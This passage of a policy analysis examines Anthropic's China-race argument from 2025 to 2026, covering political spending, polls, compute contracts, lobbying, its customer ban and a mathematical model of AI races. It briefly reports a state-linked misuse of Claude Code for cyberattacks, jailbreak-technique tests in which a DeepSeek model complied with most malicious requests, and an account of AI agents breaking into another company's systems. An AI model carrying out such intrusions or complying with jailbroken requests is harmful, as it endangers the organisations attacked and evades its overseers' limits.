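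Supporters had reduced their demand from a ten-year ban with nothing in return to a three-year ban with some federal oversight. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats still feared Republicans would force a bill through between the November elections and the new Congress in January.

### Who paid for the campaigns

The biggest spender on the industry's side was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that it raised more than $100 million to back candidates who support the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a Higher Ground Institute guide, traces $75 million of this through federal filings. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz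 gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million. The super PAC still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $10 million each to affiliates backing Democrats and Republicans, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules and has ties to three super PACs. Meta set up two super PACs for state politics. Spending on its American Edge ads is harder to count because federal election totals include issue ads only if they support or oppose a candidate.

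By November 6, according to Gage, super PACs focused on AI had reported $72.3 million of independent spending on federal races. Pro-industry groups reported $27.9 million, and groups that wanted safety rules or opposed the AI industry on populist grounds reported $44.4 million. Even if all of Anthropic's gift had gone into that spending, it would be less than half of the $44.4 million.

The gift is better evidence of Anthropic's intentions than its policy papers, because the money paid for a campaign against people using the China argument to fight regulation. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons, since rules it already follows could cost its rivals more.

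It is doubtful that the money changed anything. Fortune (2026) treated a June congressional primary in New York as a proxy fight between Anthropic and OpenAI and found no clear winner. It cited research by the polling firm Blue Rose that ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance. AI seemed to matter more by Election Day, and Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026) still judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had decided few races beyond some local ones.

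### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress. The morning after the vote, Hashim thought they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives, and he expected strong AI legislation to become much more likely. Preemption without serious federal rules now looked harder to pass.

The president can still veto a safety law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expected the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if all of them vote. On Hashim's highest numbers, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to join them. At least at the federal level, those Republicans are now the most important audience for the China argument.

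Local opposition hurt the buildout more directly. Voters decided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, across ten states. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion in American data center capacity. The ballot results probably overstate national opposition, because such votes are likely to be held where people already object to a project. Still, they show that a claim of national need did not persuade many of the communities asked to live near data centers.

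### Did Anthropic strengthen the argument?

Transformer calls Amodei a key player in spreading the framing of AI development as a race with China. The resulting criticism is that Anthropic, as a company known for its concern about safety, made the China argument more respectable, and that others then used the argument to oppose regulation.

The argument against safety laws depends on two claims: that falling behind China would be disastrous, and that safety rules would slow American companies enough for that to happen. Anthropic promoted the first claim but denied the second. In July 2025 it cited the extra protections on its Claude Opus 4 model as proof that safety measures need not slow innovation. It also used the race with China as a reason for regulation, calling transparency standards a crucial step toward "securing American AI leadership".

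That is a fair reply to anyone who accuses Anthropic of wanting weaker laws, but it is less convincing as an answer to concerns about the effect of Anthropic's words. A legislator who believes that a few months' delay could give China a permanent advantage may reject a rule with even a small chance of causing that delay. Anthropic's assurance that the rule would impose little burden would have to be very persuasive to outweigh that fear, and an opponent can repeat the warning about China without the assurance.

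Evidence that Anthropic's warnings about China influenced these fights could include a bill's opponents quoting Amodei on China, or a legislator changing position after hearing from Anthropic. An experiment could also give some people a warning about China from Anthropic and others the same warning from an investor, then ask both groups about a safety law. The public record contains little such evidence. The people who used the China argument most forcefully, such as Andreessen and Cruz, had their own reasons for making it, independent of Anthropic.

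Slight evidence suggests that Amodei lacks authority with the voters most receptive to the China argument. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. Liberals found warnings about catastrophic AI risk fairly convincing when they came from Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, but conservatives did not. An account of OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems was much more convincing. The groups were small, though, and heard these executives on AI risk, not on China.

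The race framing may also have made safety rules harder to win in China. Samm Sacks told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

### What polls and experiments found

America's New Majority Project, which wanted the China argument to work, ran the closest thing to a test of it. *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports the group's May 2024 survey of 2,000 registered voters, conducted with Newt Gingrich's company Gingrich360. The survey asked whether voters preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development. It then told them that slowing down could make China and its Communist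 Party the world leader in AI, asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, and asked how far they trusted the party to keep an agreement on limits, before repeating the first question.

Support for the fastest development rose from 19 to 33 percent, and support for limits fell from 66 to 50 percent. The shift was about as large among Democrats as among Republicans, but it varied more by age. Support for the fastest development rose from 14 to 30 percent among baby boomers and older people but only from 34 to 35 percent among Generation Z, the youngest voters. In its summary of the poll, the sponsor advised that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions" but acknowledged that rapid development remained a minority position.

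The true effect is probably smaller. The same people answered twice within one survey, and some may have changed their answers because they could tell what the questions were meant to test. No comparison group answered the question twice without hearing about China. The survey also presented the argument without a rebuttal, which rarely happens in a public fight over a bill.

An older experiment had a much better design because it assigned messages at random, but it did not ask about regulation. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a survey chapter from several years before ChatGPT, some people read that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, others read that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and a comparison group read neither. The message about staying ahead hardly changed support for military AI spending or for cooperation with China, perhaps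 because many people had already heard it. A warning about war, attributed to Elon Musk, reduced agreement with more military spending by 27 percent.

Other polls made people choose between safety and speed. Gallup's poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness, did not mention China in the choice. A Fox News poll (Balara, 2025) and an AI Policy Institute survey published by Time both mentioned China. The institute favors AI regulation.

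| Poll | People asked | Chose safety | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | 80%: keep safety and data security rules, even if development is slower | 9%: develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | About 80%: develop AI carefully | About 20%: move rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | 50%: safety limits and testing | 23%: build quickly to outpace China |

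Speed did better in the two polls that mentioned China, by 11 and 14 points. Those differences are close to the change in the Gingrich-linked survey, but the polls differ in so many other ways that the match could be a coincidence. More people chose safety than speed in all of the polls.

Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority wanted stricter AI rules even if that might give China the lead, and more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it.

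People who prefer safety rules often also care about the race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 43 percent considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats. Three times as many thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that American rules would do nothing to restrain China. Most of those men wanted a binding international agreement, which would address China without requiring weaker laws at home.

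These surveys measure voters' opinions, but a few dozen legislators and officials decided most of the fights over safety law. The China argument could have persuaded them without changing public opinion, and the surveys would not detect this.

There is even less evidence on data centers. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June and tested how safety rules affected support for a local data center, but not how mentioning China did. Asked to choose between a data center with no AI-specific rules and a ban, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose the data center. When the data center came with requirements for AI safety, security, transparency and worker retraining, support for it rose to 47 percent and support for a ban fell to 38 percent. The institute campaigns for such rules and recruited its sample from online panels, so the exact numbers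 are somewhat uncertain. But the 26-point gain suggests that Anthropic could have helped its case for data centers by asking the government to attach safety conditions.

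## 2025–2026: Anthropic's compute contracts, lobbying and refused revenue

By November 2026 Anthropic had promised to pay about $900 billion for compute, mostly in contracts it signed that year. The contracts show how much Anthropic stood to gain from faster permits and grid connections, but not whether it believed its own security argument. Two decisions from 2025, in which security conflicted with Anthropic's financial interests, are better evidence of its beliefs. It stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, and it began to seek investment from the Gulf monarchies.

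### From $50 billion to $900 billion

In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers in Texas and New York with the infrastructure company Fluidstack. It said the sites would help "maintain American AI leadership", a goal of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and that it needed them to meet growing demand from hundreds of thousands of businesses. The announcement did not mention China or military uses.

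The public learned the full size of Anthropic's compute commitments only when the company prepared to sell shares. By September 2026, the commitments it had announced added up to a little over $180 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). That was about a fifth of the total in the prospectus it filed with securities regulators that autumn. The November 2 version put the total at $895.4 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Eight days later the figure was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

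| Partner | Date | Amount | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack | November 2025 | $50 billion | "Gigawatts", with no total |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | At least $44.9 billion | Up to 1 GW |
| Amazon | April 2026 | At least $110.0 billion | Up to 5 GW |
| Google, with the chip designer Broadcom | April 2026 | At least $121.3 billion | 3.5 or 5 GW |
| SpaceX | May–October 2026 | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | More than 0.3 GW at one site |
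| Leases for Anthropic's own dedicated data centers | From about September 2026 | $125.2 billion over five years | No total |

The rows may overlap, so they don't add up to the $900.9 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, took the amounts for Microsoft, Amazon and Google from the prospectus. They are minimums that Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the capacity.

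The SpaceX deal began on looser terms. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company could leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, further agreements had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). SpaceX is also a competitor. Its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), describes training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2, one of the two sites where Anthropic rents capacity.

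The power figures are less certain than the dollar amounts. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives up to 5 GW for Amazon and about 3.5 GW for the Google and Broadcom deal, which runs from 2027 to 2031. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the Google deal at 5 GW. IDC (2026) estimates more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, the older SpaceX site in Memphis. With Microsoft's gigawatt, these deals total roughly 10 or 11 GW, not counting Fluidstack's sites. That is about a fifth of the 50 GW Anthropic said the country needed, which fits its assumption that a handful of companies would build on a similar scale. However, some of this capacity will arrive well after 2028.

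Anthropic gave investors a commercial reason for committing to so much compute so early. It told them it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" (quoted in Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). It also warned that it was competing for compute with some of the world's richest technology companies. This explanation doesn't contradict the security argument, since people deciding whether to buy shares want to know about customers and costs.

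### What faster construction was worth

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give a rough idea of what a shortage of data centers costs it. Revenue reached $17.0 billion, twelve times that of the same quarter in 2025, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. Rijo reports that Anthropic attributed the swing mainly to $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a donation-matching program and $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts.

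Anthropic said that short-term compute costs "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts, but did not give the difference. The company would have broken even if the same compute had been about 11 percent cheaper. Slow permits and grid connections may have caused part of the shortage, but Anthropic also admitted that it had underestimated its needs.

Anthropic's large compute commitments give it a further reason to keep growing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these fixed obligations with customers who can leave at any time. Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that a company that orders too little compute loses customers to its competitors, while one that orders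 too much may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic planned around a low growth forecast, which it expected to beat about nine times in ten. The company has since gained a large cushion from its November 2026 stock market listing, which raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Most of the benefit of faster permits would reach Anthropic indirectly, because other companies build and own most of the infrastructure it uses. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin. The sites named in its Fluidstack and SpaceX deals are not among the four that the Energy Department chose for data centers on federal land, so the commercial gain from Anthropic's federal land proposals looks small so far.

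Anthropic has more at stake in permits for gas plants. In July 2025 it suggested that the Environmental Protection Agency explore security exemptions in air permits for large new sources of pollution. Little more than a year later, it had a direct financial interest in how quickly such sources could start running. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's planned facilities will rely on their own gas-fired generators, with Anthropic paying whatever the fuel costs. Some power and data center agreements last 20 years.

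### Lobbying for permits and chip controls

Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying rose from $280,000 in 2023 to $720,000 in 2024, according to figures from the campaign finance tracker OpenSecrets on Longterm Wiki. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company then spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026. By then only the largest technology companies were spending more.

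The company's lobbying disclosures list the same subjects as its policy papers. In the third quarter of 2025, when it spent $1.01 million, it lobbied on export controls, energy policy and data center permits, according to Legis1, which tracks lobbying. That November it registered an outside firm, Fierce Government Relations, to lobby on energy generation, transmission and permitting, as well as AI safety and export controls. Other disclosures list interconnection and "Artificial Intelligence Energy Infrastructure".

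Anthropic also lobbied on the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. The bill would have served security interests by keeping chips from Chinese developers, and commercial interests by giving American AI companies priority. Anthropic's support for export controls in general has a similar double effect, since American data centers might get the chips that Nvidia can't sell to China. This support sets Anthropic against Nvidia, whose chips it rents, but that is a modest drawback for a company that also runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

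Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns against new data centers, links the growth in lobbying to the buildout. Its *AI Giants Anthropic and Open AI Supercharged Lobbying Spending Under Trump* (2026) compares the first five quarters of Trump's second term with the previous five and finds that Anthropic's spending rose by 494 percent and OpenAI's by 98.5 percent. The increase is real, but lobbying disclosures don't show how much a company spends on each subject or which side it takes. Anthropic also lobbied on AI safety standards, cybersecurity and health care, and in 2026 on military purchasing, the subject of a dispute with the Pentagon. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules, more than two and a half times what it spent on federal lobbying from 2023 through mid-2026.

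### The promise to cover electricity prices

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers caused. *Covering electricity price increases* begins by saying that the country must build quickly for competitiveness and national security, but that "AI companies shouldn’t leave American ratepayers to pick up the tab". It repeats the July 2025 report's figure of at least 50 GW but changes the deadline from 2028 to "the next several years".

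A data center can raise its neighbors' electricity bills in two ways. First, the utility may have to build new lines or substations to connect it, and may spread the cost over all its customers. Anthropic promised to pay the full cost of such upgrades through its own monthly charges. Second, a large new buyer pushes up the market price of power. Anthropic promised to bring new generation online to match its demand and, until then, to estimate the price increase and pay for it. It also said it was investing in systems to cut its power use when demand peaked.

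This is a concession, because Anthropic could have used the security argument to ask the public to share the cost, as countries do with other national defense. Amodei rejected that idea in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic To Cover Costs of Electricity Price Increases From Its Data Centers* (2026), saying that the country needed AI infrastructure to stay competitive but that Anthropic should pay to run its own models. He may have had little choice, since the White House was already discussing a similar agreement with large technology companies, as Plautz noted in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* (2026).

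The most important gap in the pledge is rented capacity. Anthropic made its promises for data centers that it develops with partners for its own use. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, it said only that it was "exploring further ways" to deal with the effect on prices. The pledge could therefore leave out a large share of Anthropic's computing, including the capacity it later rented at Colossus 1 in Memphis. Its minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft make up about 31 percent of the $900.9 billion. How much of that spending the pledge covers depends on whether a site that a cloud company builds largely for Anthropic counts as a joint development or a lease.

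Anthropic also gave no method for estimating price increases. Suppose five data centers, one of them Anthropic's, connect to the same regional grid and prices jump only after the fifth arrives. A method could attribute the increase to the fifth alone or to all five, so Anthropic might owe none of it, a fifth of it or all of it. Anthropic promised to work with utilities and outside experts, but it set no deadline for the new power generation and named nobody who could enforce the pledge. Fast Company described the plan as "short on details" in its headline.

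Anthropic listed the pledge in its prospectus, treating it as a cost that investors should know about. The pledge does much less for neighbors who worry about noise or air pollution. Anthropic offered them a general commitment to address environmental impacts, with water-efficient cooling as its main example.

### Refusing Chinese-owned customers

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they operate. It already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies were getting around the rule through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China or another place where Anthropic does not offer its products.

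Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services. It feared that the companies would use Claude to build tools for China's military. A more commercial concern was that Chinese companies could train new models on the answers of Anthropic's models, a practice called distillation, and then "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies.

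Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the ban would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $1.38 billion, or about $5.5 billion a year. If the executive meant $200 million to $300 million a year, Anthropic gave up roughly 4 to 5 percent of its sales. That was a noticeable sum for a company spending far more than it earned, but by the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was taking in that much every one to two days.

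The ban also benefited Anthropic commercially. It made distillation harder for its Chinese competitors and supported its reputation in Washington for taking China seriously. In the same announcement, Anthropic repeated its calls for strong export controls and faster energy projects in the United States. Someone who thinks the security argument is mainly a sales pitch could argue that Anthropic gave up the revenue to make that argument credible.

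Security concerns explain the breadth of the ban better than rivalry does, although the wish for a good reputation could also explain it. To hinder its competitors, Anthropic only needed to exclude companies that develop AI. It excluded every majority-owned subsidiary, including businesses with no AI models of their own, and refusing those businesses gave it little competitive advantage. Nor was Anthropic just following the rest of the industry, since Semafor described the ban as the first time an American AI company had limited its sales in this way.

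### Seeking money from the Gulf

Anthropic made a different choice when authoritarian governments offered to invest. CNBC had reported in 2024 that the company ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds. But in July 2025, the same week Anthropic published *Build AI in America*, WIRED reported a leaked message in which Amodei told employees that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Two months later, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round, which Anthropic announced two days before it banned Chinese-owned customers.

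Amodei acknowledged that the decision would probably enrich dictators and wrote that he was not thrilled about it. But he estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money. He wrote that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success.

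He also distinguished accepting investment from giving up control. He still opposed building large data centers in the Gulf, because they would put chips and perhaps models within reach of authoritarian governments. Anthropic had warned the White House in March that developers who moved abroad could face theft or coercion. An investor with a small stake and no say in the company's decisions would have much less power over it. But Amodei conceded that the hope of further investment could give the Gulf states some soft power over Anthropic.

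The distinction is reasonable, and it makes the two decisions of September 2025 formally consistent, because Anthropic refused Chinese-controlled customers but accepted an investor that would not control Anthropic itself. Gulf money could even support the security argument if it paid for American data centers and kept a safety-minded company at the frontier. Qatar and the Emirates are also American security partners, whereas Washington regards China as its main rival.

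That last point complicates Anthropic's description of the contest. Amodei presents it in his essays as one between democracies and autocracies, and Anthropic referred to "authoritarian regions like China" in its September announcement. If autocracy itself is the danger, Gulf monarchies should be a problem as investors. Accepting their money makes sense if the danger is a powerful rival that could use AI against the United States, but then the argument is more about American power than about democracy. Anthropic's conduct in 2025 fits this second version better.

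The amounts involved also support a more skeptical reading. Anthropic turned away a few hundred million dollars from Chinese-owned customers, but changed its position on Gulf money when the region seemed to have $100 billion or more to offer. A company that cared only about revenue would have taken the Gulf investment, and might still have announced the ban on Chinese-owned customers for its political value. Concern about keeping AI out of authoritarian hands would also explain the ban, but a company with only that concern would probably have refused the Gulf money unless it accepted Amodei's view that staying at the frontier mattered more.

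That view would be more convincing if Amodei had said in advance how much Gulf money Anthropic would accept, or what investor request would make it walk away. The ban is still good evidence that security concerns affected whom Anthropic would sell to, but nothing in the record shows that those concerns made it give up compute or capital it needed to grow.

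## December 2025–May 2026: the case for a 12-to-24-month lead

By the end of 2025 Anthropic was again basing its case about China mainly on chips, as Amodei had done in January. It still mentioned electricity, but as one of China's strengths, and in its main statements on China it no longer asked Washington to do anything about American power supply. In May 2026 the company said it wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months in the capability of the best models by 2028, and argued that a lead of that size would also make AI safer. A simple 2013 model of AI races supports that argument, but only if the lead is over the nearest competitor and the effort to gain it does not make that competitor much more afraid of losing.

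### From power plants to chips

On December 2, 2025, Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified before a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, stressed above all that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant "controllable factor" that could let China close the gap in AI.

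The shift happened largely because compute is "controllable." Chhabra wrote that frontier AI depends on energy, talent and compute, and that China was investing heavily in all three but lagged meaningfully only in compute. The US government can withhold chips, but it can't stop China from building power plants or training engineers.

Energy came first on his list of China's advantages. He repeated the July comparison of new generating capacity and added one about reserve margins, the spare capacity a grid keeps above peak demand. China's reserve margin is 80 to 100 percent, while American regional grids typically have about 15 percent. He warned that a power shortage could hold back American data centers. Yet he recommended only tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, limits on remote access to American compute and models, and voluntary standards for "trusted AI" among allies.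 He may have left out power because the Foreign Relations Committee does not oversee the grid. Anthropic was lobbying on energy and permits that same quarter.

The proposed standards could urge developers to test models for safety before release and publish the results, which leading Chinese labs mostly did not do. Chhabra expected allied countries to prefer American models as a result, so the proposal would have helped Anthropic's sales as well as safety.

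His main evidence of danger supports the case for a lead less well. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The US lead over China in AI models did not prevent the attack, and might even have led the attackers to choose an American model. The episode is a better argument for monitoring customers and restricting access than for extending the lead.

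The entente strategy of 2024 had sought a lead mostly for military and diplomatic advantage. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26, 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*), Amodei also wanted the lead to allow time to build AI carefully. He admitted that building it carefully was in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead. He called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop.

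His solution was to deny those countries chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years. This would give democracies a "buffer" they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully while still finishing comfortably ahead. He expected only a "slight moderation" in the pace. Competition among companies within democracies would have to be addressed separately, through common laws and industry standards.

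The essay also contains a warning that bears on Anthropic's own 2025 requests. Amodei wrote that data centers already accounted for a substantial part of American economic growth, and that this tied technology companies' financial interests to the government's political interests. He thought the effects were already visible in companies' reluctance to criticize the government and in the government's support for "extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI". If he is right, the buildout can weaken safety scrutiny even if no one cites China as a reason. He did not conclude that the country should build less, and in the same part of the essay he dismissed data center bans as a remedy for the wrong problem.

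### The two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published its paper on competition with China on May 14, 2026. ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) noted that President Trump was visiting China at the time, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* called the timing no coincidence. The paper describes two possible versions of 2028.

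| | Commanding lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| American policy | Closes gaps in chip controls and curbs model copying | Leaves the gaps open or loosens controls |
| Best models | American models 12–24 months ahead, with the lead growing | Chinese models a few months behind |
| Use at home | AI transforms cybersecurity, finance, health care and science | China adopts AI quickly across its economy and military |
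| Markets abroad | Chinese firms sell mainly to a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centers spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Cybersecurity | Democracies find and fix weaknesses first | Chinese military hackers get further into critical systems |

In the first scenario, China would not get the capabilities that American labs release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. The scenarios illustrate Anthropic's view but do not test it, because they leave out the possibility that China catches up despite tighter US controls or that the American lead survives looser ones.

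Anthropic divided the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of the best models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, by which it meant political stability during the economic upheaval. It proposed no policies for resilience. It ranked intelligence first but conceded that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. In this, it partly accepted Jeffrey Ding's point that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention.

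Estimates of the US lead in compute vary widely. Anthropic cited an analysis that put Huawei's output, measured by total processing performance, at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, or gaps of 25 to 1 and 50 to 1. Five months earlier, Chhabra had testified that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's and that companies produced perhaps a hundred times as many, which implies something like 400 to 1. Anthropic also cited a study that expected American access to compute to be about 11 times that of China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. This last figure may be the most useful of the three because it covers all the compute each side can get, and Chinese developers do not rely only on Chinese chips.

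Much of the paper is about how Chinese companies get access to restricted American chips. Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to US government and media reports, DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned chips. The Financial Times had reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Existing controls did not prevent this last practice because they covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

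Anthropic also accused Chinese labs of distilling American models on a large scale, using answers collected through thousands of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google had made similar complaints. Distillation would harm Anthropic's business even if it didn't harm national security, but a Chinese lab that copies an American model does shorten the American lead.

The paper made three requests of policymakers:

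1. Close the gaps in controls on chips, foreign data centers and chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
2. Deter distillation, for example by making clear in law that it is illegal and by helping American labs share information about it.
3. Promote the export of American AI hardware and models.

None of them concerns power plants, permits or grid connections in the United States. That makes sense given Anthropic's own figures. If the United States has 11 times China's compute, it could reach 22 times by doubling its own compute or halving China's. Halving China's would be hard, but it would not require another 50 GW. Anthropic still needed new American data centers to serve customers and train models, but by May 2026 they played a much smaller part in its argument about China.

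### Where 12 to 24 months could come from

Anthropic did not show how it arrived at a lead of 12 to 24 months, but a rough calculation gives a similar range. Aschenbrenner's growth rates are threefold a year for both compute and algorithms. At those rates, a lab with one-eleventh of the leader's compute has about as much as the leader had 26 months earlier. If the lab also had the leader's newest algorithms, its models would trail by about 13 months.

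Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, a smaller lead than this calculation suggests, given the US advantage in chips. Stopping smuggling, the use of foreign data centers and distillation could add a year or more to the lead if they explain most of the shortfall, but tighter controls would add much less if Chinese talent and published research explain most of it. The paper does not estimate how much each contributes.

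Chhabra had told senators in December that "the race is ours to lose". The May paper's claim that there is no finish line is hard to reconcile with its talk of locking in a lead during a limited window. The two are consistent only if leads grow by themselves. Anthropic believes they do, because more compute allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and because AI models increasingly help to build their successors. A country could then fall permanently behind even with no finish line, which would look to Beijing much like losing a race.

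### Why a lead might make AI safer

Anthropic's first reason is that a close race could pressure companies to release models without careful testing and make governments reluctant to regulate.

A second reason concerns which country's labs lead. Anthropic reported that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In US government tests using a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These are good reasons to prefer that American labs reach dangerous capabilities first, but they don't show that a two-year lead is safer than a six-month one.

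The most concrete benefit of a lead is time for defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. With its help, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in a month than in all of 2025. Restricting a model protects people only until someone else has a similar one, so each month of lead gives defenders another month to repair their systems. This benefit also depends on the developer delaying general sale of the model.

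### A model of speed against safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of how leads relate to safety. It was written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, well before the current competition with China. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

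The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team wins and succeeds, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team considers a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, it considers the two equally bad.

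Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap *D*. The leader chooses safety *s*. The second team can then do one of two things:

- It can stay behind. The leader wins, and the second team's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.
- It can overtake. To make up the gap it has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, with an expected payoff of just below *s* − *D*.

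It has no reason to overtake as long as (1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*. Subtracting *s* from both sides gives *es* ≤ *D*, or

*s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants *s* to be as high as possible, because *s* is also its own chance of avoiding disaster. The most it can sustain is therefore *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. This matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give for public information. It is best read as an upper limit, because the second team loses nothing by planning to take greater risks in a race it expects to lose, and that threat can keep the leader's safety anywhere from *D* to *D*/*e*.

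With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can sustain safety of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1 while the technology and the gap stay the same, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. The second team minds losing more, so it would accept greater risks to win, and the leader has to move faster to stay ahead of it.

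In the model, a gap of 1 means a lead large enough to allow complete safety, not a lead of one month. To connect the model with Anthropic's target, suppose complete safety would delay a project by 40 months, a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

| Lead | Gap *D* | Highest safety at *e* = 0.5 | Highest safety at *e* = 1 |
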